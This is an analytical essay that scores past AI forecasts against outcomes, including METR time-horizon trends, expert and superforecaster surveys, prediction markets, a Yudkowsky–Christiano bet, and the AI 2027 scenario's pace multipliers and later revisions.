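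The paper's projected rate looks accurate so far. A time horizon of 181 minutes in August 2025 that doubles every 4.1 months would reach about 27 hours in September 2026, 0.6 doublings below Astra's 40 hours. Epoch AI, where several of the paper's researchers work, uses the same method for the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index has been rising by about 14 points a year, and Naam's rule of thumb is that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Together these imply a doubling every 4.3 months, close to the paper's projection.

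The weak point is the assumption that one number describes a model's capability. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and a model can be better at other things. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI, reports that Astra scores 166 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software tests alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. If future gains come mainly in mathematics, the index could stay on trend while the time horizon falls behind.

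It is also unclear what a 17-week task would be. Cotra points out that nobody can usefully split a one-hour debugging job among several people, whereas a month-long project often goes faster when a team divides it up. Many long projects may be collections of shorter tasks. In the extreme case, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on projects of any size, and the time horizon would stop being informative after that. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project so cleanly might itself be a two-month task. A colleague of hers has suggested measuring long tasks by how long they take a large team, which would make the 2028 forecasts hard to compare with the results.

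### Exponential growth, rate and level

| Forecast | Rate | Level, against 40 hours in September 2026 | Open until |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trend, March 2025 | Too slow: 7 months | 2.6 doublings too low | Early 2031, for month-long tasks |
| METR staff, late 2025 | Too slow: about 4.5 months | Median about 1 doubling too low | 31 December 2026 |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | Close: about 4 months | 0.6 doublings too low | October 2028 |
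| Cotra, January 2026 | Too slow: about 5.7 months | Median 0.7 doublings too low | 31 December 2026 |
| LessWrong post, early 2026 | No clear slowdown yet | None given | End of 2027 |

The figures for the staff and Cotra compare their year-end medians with a September result, so their final errors may be larger. The rates in those two rows are the ones their medians imply.

The time horizon has kept growing exponentially, in the sense that it still multiplies by a similar factor every few months. All five forecasts assumed this, so it doesn't favour any of them. It is also a looser claim than that of Kwa and colleagues, who described a single exponential from 2019 to 2025. Growth did not continue at that constant rate. The results fit an exponential that became steeper around 2024, or possibly a curve that is still getting steeper.

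The verdicts on the *rate* of growth are the firmest. Even a 10% error, more than any variation in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis produced, would put the present doubling time between about 3.2 and 4 months, well below seven. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people. If it did, the longest tasks would look too short, and the true growth would be even faster than METR's estimate.

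The level of the time horizons is much less certain. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Astra's 40 hours could then be 17 or 92. At 17 hours, Cotra's January median would have been too high, and at 92 her March guess would have been nearly right. This doesn't change how the end-of-year forecasts are scored, since they are about the figure METR publishes. But an error of less than about one doubling, such as Cotra's or Ho and colleagues', may reflect how METR timed people as much as how well the forecaster understood AI.

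## Surveys, prediction markets and bets

The time-horizon forecasts described so far came from individuals and small groups, and nearly all started from METR's chart. Surveys and markets collect answers from many people on many measures, so they also show how well forecasters predict test scores, company revenue and public opinion.

### The underestimates of 2021 and 2022

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, organised a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted AI test scores for each of the next four years. The best AI system at the time scored about 7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters' median prediction for June 2022 was about 13%, but the actual score was about 50%, a level they hadn't expected before 2025. On MMLU they expected about 57%, but the best system reached about 68%.

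A year later the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate forecasting. The tournament rewarded both accuracy and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants worked through four stages, starting in June 2022, and made their last changes on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

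By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
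| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by 65 to 1, but the four results are closely related, so the evidence is probably closer in strength to that of a single row.

The experts may also have been lucky that the subject was AI. On climate technology, both groups overestimated progress, and the experts were further off. They forecast that direct air capture would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2024, the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. If experts tend to expect more of new technology in their own field, that would have helped them on AI and hurt them on climate, regardless of how much they knew about either.

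Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median of everybody's forecasts did much better than a typical individual but still didn't beat the trend rule. The simple rules were hard to beat partly because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

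### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest ran its first survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 people took part. It recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter, so they were not a representative sample of AI researchers. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior. 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

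The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes. The last column shows the forecast rise as a percentage of the actual rise, so 100% is a perfect forecast. The last two rows measure both rises in doublings.

| Measure | Starting value given | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast rise / actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
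| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 66% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 454% |

The FrontierMath forecast came within a point of the outcome because it combined two groups whose errors offset each other. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a score of about 24%, when the previous best was 2%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was around 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. A different mix of early and late answers would have made the combined forecast much less accurate.

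The o3 announcement also complicates the ranking of individual forecasters. The AI Futures Project reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, ranked 41st of 413 overall but 8th among the 138 who had forecast before the announcement.

Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) explain in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they told respondents the best score on Cybench was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. On the log-odds scale, which allows for the ceiling at 100%, going from 35% to the median forecast of 62% is the same gain as going from 45% to 71%. The outdated figure could therefore account for about 9 of the 20 points by which the median fell short. Epoch AI suggests two further reasons, based on the few dozen explanations respondents gave. Some didn't extrapolate the existing trend, and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores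 on a test of hacking.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was too high. Many respondents expected companies to train their models hard for this test, and they were probably right. Epoch AI found it puzzling that scores still stopped near 81%, since 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model.

Respondents could also give 80% intervals, though only 35% to 40% of those answering each question gave a usable one. The intervals contained the outcome 70% to 87% of the time on the five tests, but only 58% of the time for revenue. The 87% for SWE-bench Verified does not show good calibration, because it comes from 146 people forecasting a single outcome.

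The survey gives little support for expecting human-level machine intelligence in 2030. AI Futures Project remarks that the results would "naively indicate" that such systems are on course for that year, because the test forecasts were about right and the forecasters' median date was 2030. But people who expected them after 2030 did slightly better on the tests than people who expected them sooner, with average scores of +0.06 and −0.01 on a leaderboard running from about −6 to 2. The difference could easily be chance. If both groups predicted 2025 equally well, the 2025 results can't be used to judge which group is right about 2030.

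### Grading the answers

The organisers had written detailed rules but still needed a good deal of judgement. The RE-Bench question specified the original seven tasks, but the score of 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of them. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. Cotra, a survey participant, notes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that Anthropic had reimplemented only 39 of the 40 Cybench tasks, of which Opus 4.5 solved 32.

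Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld outcome as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The correction doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 points. It also put the best AI system just above, rather than below, the 72.4% scored by computer science students. Epoch AI had called the forecast "fairly close" before the correction. A major update in July 2025 also changed most of the tasks, so the starting score of 24.5% and the final score don't measure quite the same thing.

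Four questions depended on how OpenAI rated the dangers of its own models. Respondents gave a 60% chance that its rating for cybersecurity risk would rise to "medium" by the end of 2025, and 65% for model autonomy. They gave a 30% chance of a rise to "high" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 40% for persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its rating system and dropped persuasion as a category, so the organisers voided the persuasion question.

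The weapons question was harder to grade because OpenAI still tracked that danger but defined it differently. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to void this question as well, but the final grade was "yes". Epoch AI argues that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old definition. Metaculus' copy of the question, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI*, was still unresolved in July 2026, with a forecast of 10%.

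With the weapons question graded "yes", the median answers to the three remaining questions have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. If the organisers had voided that question, as they first planned, the average for the other two would have been 0.14.

### Why good test forecasts did not mean good real-world forecasts

Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters were mostly right about test scores and had mixed results on everything else. It found the revenue result most surprising because these forecasters, who were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone, guessed only half the actual figure.

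Part of the revenue error came from another outdated starting value. The $4.7 billion starting figure relied on an August 2024 report about OpenAI, but by the end of that year the three companies' total was nearer $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times. Applying that growth to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, which removes almost half of the error as measured in doublings. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, as many respondents extrapolated from past growth of two or three times a year, while revenue grew 4.8 times.

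Cotra came third in the whole survey and made the same mistake. She forecast revenue of $17 billion, and her forecasts were too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath. At first she blamed misreading the revenue question as asking for the 2025 total instead of December's revenue times twelve. She then realised that she had probably just multiplied the starting value she was given, so the misreading would have made no difference.

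The contrast between tests and revenue also depends on the units. A test score can't exceed 100%, which limits how far an optimistic forecast can fall short, while revenue has no ceiling. The predicted rise was 66% of the actual rise for revenue, 57% for Cybench and 74% for OSWorld, so by this measure the revenue forecast was better than the Cybench forecast and not much worse than the OSWorld one. If the graders had kept their first figure for OSWorld, its share would have been 85%.

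The forecast of public concern failed more clearly. Respondents expected the share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem to more than quadruple, but it rose by less than half. Some expected job losses or safety worries to alarm the public. But Gallup, the polling company, asks for the most important problem, so AI has to displace worries such as crime or the cost of living, and tests of AI systems don't measure whether it does.

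Respondents who gave high forecasts on one question tended to do so on most of the others. Events didn't follow that pattern, because companies bought much more AI than expected while the public remained mostly unconcerned. Knowing how capable the models would be was therefore not enough to predict either result. Epoch AI points out that there was also less past data on revenue and public concern to extrapolate from. However, two questions from a single year aren't strong evidence that real-world effects are always harder to forecast.

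### What the later panels changed

The 2022 tournament collected one set of forecasts to compare with later results. The Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month and repeats some questions, so it can show how people change their minds. Its report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), includes the survey questions and their results in appendices.

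One question in the 2022 tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. LEAP instead defines AGI and asks whether most of its own panellists will agree that some system meets the definition.

When a survey asks panellists what other panellists will say, their answers can be mistaken for the probabilities of the events themselves. After the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) appeared, commenters objected that the Institute's report had made this mistake with one question. Respondents had predicted how the panel would later divide over several scenarios, and the report presented their answers as the scenarios' probabilities. Similarly, a model that predicts a candidate will get 55% of the vote may put her chance of winning far higher than 55%. The Institute corrected the wording.

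The panel's survey of April and May 2026 included a question on METR's time horizon at 80% reliability. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median end-of-year forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes.

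The expert forecast amounted to 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one about every seven months. That was METR's old long-run rate, and growth was clearly faster by April 2026. The starting value of 1.5 hours was out of date here too, because a stronger model, Mythos Preview, existed before the survey opened, although its time horizon wasn't public. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* explains that METR had tested a version from February or March.

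With seven months left, a 13% increase would have been enough to pass all three medians, and later results suggest that this increase has happened. Second-hand accounts of the update by Kinniment and colleagues suggest that GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon is about 40 hours. If so, its 80% time horizon would be about 3.7 hours even with Claude Opus 4.5's unusually large gap between the two, or 7 to 10 hours with the gap typical of earlier models. The question stays open until 31 December, but the medians will probably prove too low.

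The panel's longer-term forecasts fit poorly with its short-term ones. The median expert expected an 80% time horizon of 8 hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 takes 1.2 doublings in three to four years, after 1.2 doublings in the previous eight months. The superforecasters said 2028, which still implies a marked slowdown, and the public said 2037. Some panellists may have had a reason to expect progress to slow sharply in 2027, or they may have answered the two questions separately without comparing their answers.

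### Markets that keep moving

A survey records what people thought in one month, while a market price can change with every new result. These updates don't always make the market more accurate. In September 2025, traders on Manifold gave a 30% chance that the best model released by the end of August 2026 would have a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. By December the price had halved to 15%. The longest time horizon METR had measured had risen only from 2 hours 17 minutes to 2 hours 42 minutes over those months, and traders may have expected the slow progress to continue.

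METR's figure of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview then ruled out all but the top two ranges, 16 to 24 hours and 24 or more. A strict reader could object that METR measured an early version, not the one Anthropic launched in April.

The market on the best time horizon of 2026 is still open. In February, Manifold traders gave a 34% chance that it would exceed 24 hours, 14% that it would exceed 40 and 5% that it would exceed 50. If growth continues at its recent pace, the result will fall in a range they considered very unlikely. Their forecast of the growth rate was more accurate. In another Manifold market, the median forecast for the doubling time was just under four months, close to the 3.6 months Faisal reports.

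Many of these markets are tiny. Manifold's market *What will be the best normalized score achieved* copied the survey's RE-Bench question, and its prices implied a median of about 1.26, which was further from the outcome of 1.13 than the survey's forecast of 1.1. When Metaculus copied the survey's questions, only three to five people answered each one. Early in 2025, they forecast a FrontierMath score of 14% for the end of the year, although OpenAI had already reported about 24%.

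Many forecasters on Metaculus have predicted when the first "weakly general" AI system will become publicly known. To qualify, a single system has to pass a kind of Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and learn to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The median forecast moved from the early 2040s at the start of 2022 to the late 2020s about a year later.

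This shift shows that forecasters changed their minds. People often cite it as evidence that AI is arriving sooner than expected, but nobody can score either date until the question resolves. A large revision doesn't prove that the earlier forecast was careless, since forecasters should respond to surprising news. Medians that kept moving in the same direction year after year would be better evidence of a fault, because forecasters who use their information well should be as likely to move to a later date as to an earlier one. The resolution rule is also outdated. It defines the Turing test by reference to the Loebner Prize, which is no longer held, so the resolution date depends partly on when somebody decides that an equivalent test is good enough.

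### How much one bet can show

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers, have long disagreed about whether AI progress will be abrupt or gradual. In early 2022 they recorded their probabilities that an AI system would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In 2025 Gemini Deep Think, a Google system, reached the gold-medal standard with 35 points, up from the 28 that earned a silver in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

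Yudkowsky won, but both men had thought a gold medal unlikely. The likelihood ratio is

0.16 / 0.08 = 2

so somebody who had trusted the two equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, or 67% to 33%. (His "at least" means that the ratio could be somewhat higher.) If no system had succeeded, the ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.1 in Christiano's favour, and hardly anyone would have changed their mind.

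A cash bet would have made Yudkowsky's victory look much bigger. At a price halfway between their probabilities, he would have staked $12 to win $88 from Christiano, and both would have considered it a good deal. Yudkowsky would have won more than seven times his stake on a result he considered only twice as likely as Christiano did.

Suppose the two kept disagreeing in the same way, 16% against 8%, on a series of independent questions, and Yudkowsky's figure was always the correct probability. About five times in six the event wouldn't happen, and the result would count slightly against him. On average it would take around 87 questions for the evidence to favour him by 20 to 1. Larger disagreements take fewer questions to settle. The tournament's superforecasters gave the Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance, so the same result favours Yudkowsky over them by about 7 to 1.

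The result is even weaker evidence about their wider disagreement. Yudkowsky gave 16% because he generally expected sudden jumps, but a silver medal followed by a gold a year later could just as well be gradual progress that was faster than Christiano expected.

Bets can also take years to produce even this much evidence. Lee made one with a friend in 2010 about autonomous vehicles, and it came due in March 2026. Forecasters learn more per year by stating many probabilities at once, as Cotra did in January 2026. Besides her numerical forecasts, she listed five things AI would probably be able to do by the end of the year, such as organising a child's birthday party, and five it probably wouldn't, such as organising a wedding for 100 guests. She expected to be right about four in each list.

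Such forecasts are harder to grade than forecasts of test scores. One of Cotra's forecasts was that AI would not write a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal could publish. By the summer she had decided that this forecast had clearly failed, but when she scored it in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

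## Scoring a whole scenario: AI 2027

Most of the forecasts described so far consist of a number and a date. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and several colleagues, is a forecast written as a story. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that speed up its own research. The company fully automates coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year.

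A story this detailed is bound to be wrong somewhere. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalls that he and his co-authors gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular kind of goal their fictional AIs end up with. A story with only ten independent details, each 80% likely, would have an 11% chance of being right about all ten. Asking which parts came true, and how early or late, is more useful than asking whether the whole story did.

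To score the scenario, a grader has to turn the text into separate claims. Some passages already contain a quantity and a date, such as OpenBrain's valuation of $500 billion in June 2025. OpenBrain is fictional, so the grader also has to pick a real company to compare it with. For financial figures, the authors picked OpenAI. The appendices contain more numbers, including those in a model of when AI will become a "superhuman coder". Other sentences, such as "The world sees its first glimpse of AI agents", contain no number, so the grader can only judge whether they fit what happened.

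Lifland also thought AI would probably progress more slowly than the story describes. He put the story's timing at about the 20th percentile of his own forecast, with a median in the early 2030s. His forecast could therefore still be right if slower progress proves the story wrong.

### The pace multiplier

The authors summarise their results with the pace multiplier. For a single claim it is

pace multiplier = months the scenario took to reach a level / months it really took

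If the scenario reached some level in month 8 and real AI systems reached it in month 12, the multiplier is 8/12 ≈ 0.67. If that pace continued, an event from month 24 of the scenario would happen in month 36.

This way of counting can make a small delay look more serious. A LessWrong post, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), concluded that progress was "roughly one month behind the scenario", since the predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September. But August was only about four months after publication, so a month's delay means a pace multiplier of about 0.8. At that pace, events that the scenario placed 21 months after publication would take 26. The one-month estimate was also generous, because the scenario predicted a best score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the actual best score was still 80.9% at the end of the year.

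### The first official grading

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project assessed its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Its main finding was that progress on the measurable claims had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

AI 2027's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was one of its least accurate. It predicted that the top score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 74.5%, an increase about a fifth as large as predicted.

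Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario, and the authors gave that a multiplier of 0.44. So little time had elapsed that the exact dates matter a lot. Dividing the time from early April to June by the time from early April to the beginning of October gives anything from a third to a half, depending on whether the first period stops at the start or the end of June.

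Computing power was mostly on schedule. The size of the largest training run may have been an exception, since the authors knew of none substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025. They were very unsure of this because AI companies disclose little about their training.

The lowest multiplier, 0.17, was for AI software research *uplift*, meaning how many times faster a company's research goes with help from AI. AI 2027 started with too high an estimate of uplift. It was written before METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. The forecasters later lowered their estimate for early 2025, and their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their old one for the beginning of the story.

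Kokotajlo and Lifland have since pointed out that uplift grew about as quickly as they had expected, but from a lower starting point. They still graded it against their original estimate, which made their score worse. That was the right choice, because otherwise forecasters could improve their scores by revising the baseline. But as a result, 0.17 is a poor measure of how fast uplift grew.

The overall score depends heavily on how the grader combines the predictions. The authors first averaged within categories such as computing power, then across categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the details. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so that category makes up almost half of the simple average. If those seven had averaged 100%, the other eight would have averaged 53%.

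The table shows the start date each figure implies for the scenario's final year, in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence. In the scenario, that year starts in January 2027, 21 months after publication.

| Way of averaging | Pace multiplier | Start of the final year |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest category average | 0.58 | April 2028 |
| Headline figure | 0.65 | December 2027 |
| Mean of single predictions | 0.75 | August 2027 |
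| Median of single predictions | 0.84 | May 2027 |

The choice of average therefore moves the date by up to eleven months. The forecasters prefer to average by category because they are less unsure about the amount of computing power than about how capable it will make AI. This reason is sensible, and it led them to the figure less flattering to their scenario. Their choice would be even more convincing if they had fixed the weights before they knew the results.

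Averaging multipliers can also give contradictory results. Suppose one prediction came true twice as fast as expected and another half as fast. Their multipliers are 2 and 0.5, and the mean is 1.25, which suggests that progress was faster than expected. But the first took half as long as expected and the second twice as long, so the mean time was also 1.25 times what was expected, which suggests that progress was slower. The geometric mean avoids this contradiction because it is 1 in both cases.

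If the 65% pace continued, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected companies' computing power and staff to grow more slowly, so they moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### Two lines for the time horizon

METR's 80% time horizon received two very different grades. The April 2025 timelines model produced many possible paths for it, and the authors graded progress against a central path among those that led to a superhuman coder in March 2027. By the end of 2025, after an adjustment for TH1.1, progress had been 1.04 times as fast as on this path, which put it about eleven days ahead over the nine months from April to December. But the graph that the authors had originally shared showed a different line, because it contained an error. Progress had been only 0.66 times as fast as on that line, which put it about three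 months behind over the same period.

The case for using the graph is that the public saw it. Anyone who relied on it expected a longer time horizon than METR measured. If forecasters could replace a published line with the one they had meant to publish, some would look for errors only after a bad result.

A mistake in drawing a graph is not evidence about AI, so the model's correct output is a better test of whether the assumptions behind *AI 2027* were sound. That output still deserves less credit than a published forecast, because the authors had to choose one of many paths to represent the scenario, a choice they did not have with the graph.

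I would count 0.66 as the result for the forecast and 1.04 as evidence about the model. The published grading gives both numbers, so readers can choose between them. It adds that if the forecasters had used their newer model in April 2025, the result would have been somewhere between the two. That forecast can't be scored because it was never made, but the remark shows how much the grade depends on the model.

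A critic writing as titotal published a long critique of the AI 2027 timelines model in 2025. The team had meanwhile changed the version on its website without announcing it, for which it later apologised. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says the team never asked people to trust the model completely and used other evidence as well. It argues that judgement combined with a model is better than judgement alone. This is a reasonable defence of modelling, but it makes it harder to tell what the forecast is. If the model's output, the graph and the team's own views differ, a good result for one isn't automatically a good result for the others.

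### A better score in August

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (16 August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised their estimate of the pace of AI progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. They used about 75% for their own forecasts. At that pace, AI would reach the "automated coder" stage in mid-2027. At this stage, the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

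Part of the increase may come from changes in what the authors graded. They dropped old predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, which had done badly, and those for late-2025 computing power, which had mostly done well. They also split uplift into two estimates, for public and internal AI systems, and left out China's computing power for lack of data. Each change is defensible, but together they mean the rise from 65% to 75% doesn't show how much AI sped up between February and August.

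The largest error in August was about public attention. The scenario predicted that AI would become a more prominent issue in a particular opinion survey, but it did not. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* suggests that the survey may have been the wrong measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to its writers than a year before. A reader objected that people who work on AI mostly meet others who care about it, so the survey was more trustworthy than the writers' impression. One of the writers agreed that someone with no other information should trust the survey.

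The same author suggested that perhaps they should have left out public attention, because the speed of AI progress doesn't depend on whether the public notices. The argument is sound and would have been in April 2025 too, but the authors thought of it only after the prediction had failed, and removing the prediction would have improved the scenario's score. Moving it to a separate list would be better than deleting it, because readers could still see that the authors had overestimated public attention, without counting this as slow progress in AI.

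### The revision of 10 November

Less than three months later, the authors changed their forecasts drastically, mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic, described earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude from the study that AI alone had sped up the company's progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. (METR measured a factor of 1.9, and AI's 80% share of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, which also gives about 1.7.) They calculate that this speedup is five months ahead of the scenario.

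In month 19, AI had reached an acceleration that the scenario placed in month 24, which gives a pace multiplier of 24/19 ≈ 1.26. In February the multiplier for uplift had been 0.17. The two aren't quite comparable, since the earlier figure was about software research and the later one is about overall progress. Even so, a measure that can go from far behind schedule to well ahead in nine months is hard to rely on. Neither figure comes from a direct measurement.

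Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the authors' three, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. His August estimates for coding show why. He thought that AI made programmers about twice as fast, that the speedup minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of 20 times. Growing from 1 to 19 would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

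If METR is right, the result is strong evidence against the August model's near-term forecast. A rival forecaster who had given the result a 20% chance would gain on Kokotajlo's version by at least 5 to 1. The result also counts against an earlier revision from December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had, largely because the team now expected less speed-up from AI before then. On this question, the original scenario now looks closer to the truth than the model that replaced it.

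However, the measurement behind this miss is uncertain. If 80% of the extra speed is due to AI, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up implies an AI contribution of 1.24 to 2.6. At the lower end, the August model might have had little to explain. Outsiders can't check where in that range the true value lies because of Anthropic's redactions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complains that the report "is missing too much".

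The result also doesn't confirm the rest of the scenario, in which faster research produces better AI, which makes research faster still, until progress becomes explosive. We would see a speed-up of 1.7 on the way to explosive progress, but we would also see it if AI gave research a large boost that later levelled off. Forecasts based on these two possibilities would differ for 2027 but be nearly the same for November 2026.

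All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development substantially. This means an AI that a company would rather rely on by itself than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of such an AI before 2029. The authors also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

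They reached these forecasts by several routes:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending recent gains in "research taste" (the ability to choose good research ideas) | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that Anthropic staff report | mid-2028 |
| August model, keeping only the paths that match METR's estimate | median of February 2027 |

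The agreement is less impressive than it may look, because the methods use overlapping evidence, much of it from Anthropic. The last method also discards paths that don't fit a new result, which is a normal way to update a forecast and is fine if the model is basically right. But fewer than 4% of the paths in Kokotajlo's version predicted a speed-up this large, so the new median is based on paths that had seemed unlikely. Lifland and colleagues discuss why the model was wrong but reach no firm conclusion. If its structure is at fault, the surviving paths may be no better a guide to 2027 than the discarded ones. Adding Lifland and colleagues' estimate of a 1.2-fold speed-up in May also moved the predicted date later, so the result is sensitive to the choice of evidence.

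After publishing the scenario, the authors moved their forecasts later during 2025, then earlier again. In AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August Lifland still thought his old median of 2030 for a superhuman coder was proving more accurate than the original model's December 2028. By November his median for a superhuman AI *researcher*, a more demanding milestone, was 2027. Changes this large within three months suggest that the August forecasts were too confident.

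The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the November revision goes in the right direction, but that people should have made much of that change months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. If he is right, part of the surprise came from the authors not using that evidence. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### Three work weeks by the end of 2026

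The time horizon gives nearly the opposite impression. On the April 2025 model's central path, the 80% time horizon reaches about three work weeks, or 120 hours, at the end of 2026. Second-hand accounts of Kinniment and colleagues' November update imply that GPT-6 Astra's is between 3.7 and 10 hours. The forecast is therefore 12 to 32 times as high, or 3.6 to 5 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, closing that gap would take 13 to 18 months from Astra's release in September.

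The forecast is formally open until 31 December, and unreleased models may be ahead of Astra, but meeting the forecast would take a very large jump. Naam compares the scenario with data on real work inside AI companies and finds that it overestimates AI there too.

Progress had matched this same path almost exactly in February, with a multiplier of 1.04. The path must then have been close to the best measured value, which was still only 1.5 hours in April 2026. To reach 120 hours by December, the path had to double at least 6.3 times in a year, or once every 1.9 months. The good match at the end of 2025 showed only that the early, slower part of the path was about right.

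A steep curve also makes the pace multiplier look better than the error in hours. Progress can run at 75% of the predicted pace while the time horizon is only a small fraction of the predicted one. Suppose, as a rough comparison, that the predicted path rose exponentially from 1.5 to 120 hours during 2026. The path would have passed Astra's estimated range between mid-March and early June, 11 to 14 months after the scenario came out. Astra took 17 months, which gives a multiplier of 0.67 to 0.83, close to the August grading. But by early September the path would have reached about 29 hours, three to eight times the estimate for Astra.

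Another reason not to treat the time horizon as a clean test of the scenario is that the authors' newer model gives a very different value for it. On the path designed to match the speed of *AI 2027*, the 80% time horizon reaches about a year by the end of 2026, or around 2,000 work hours. That is 17 times the three weeks from the older model. If the scenario is compatible with both values, it doesn't really predict either.

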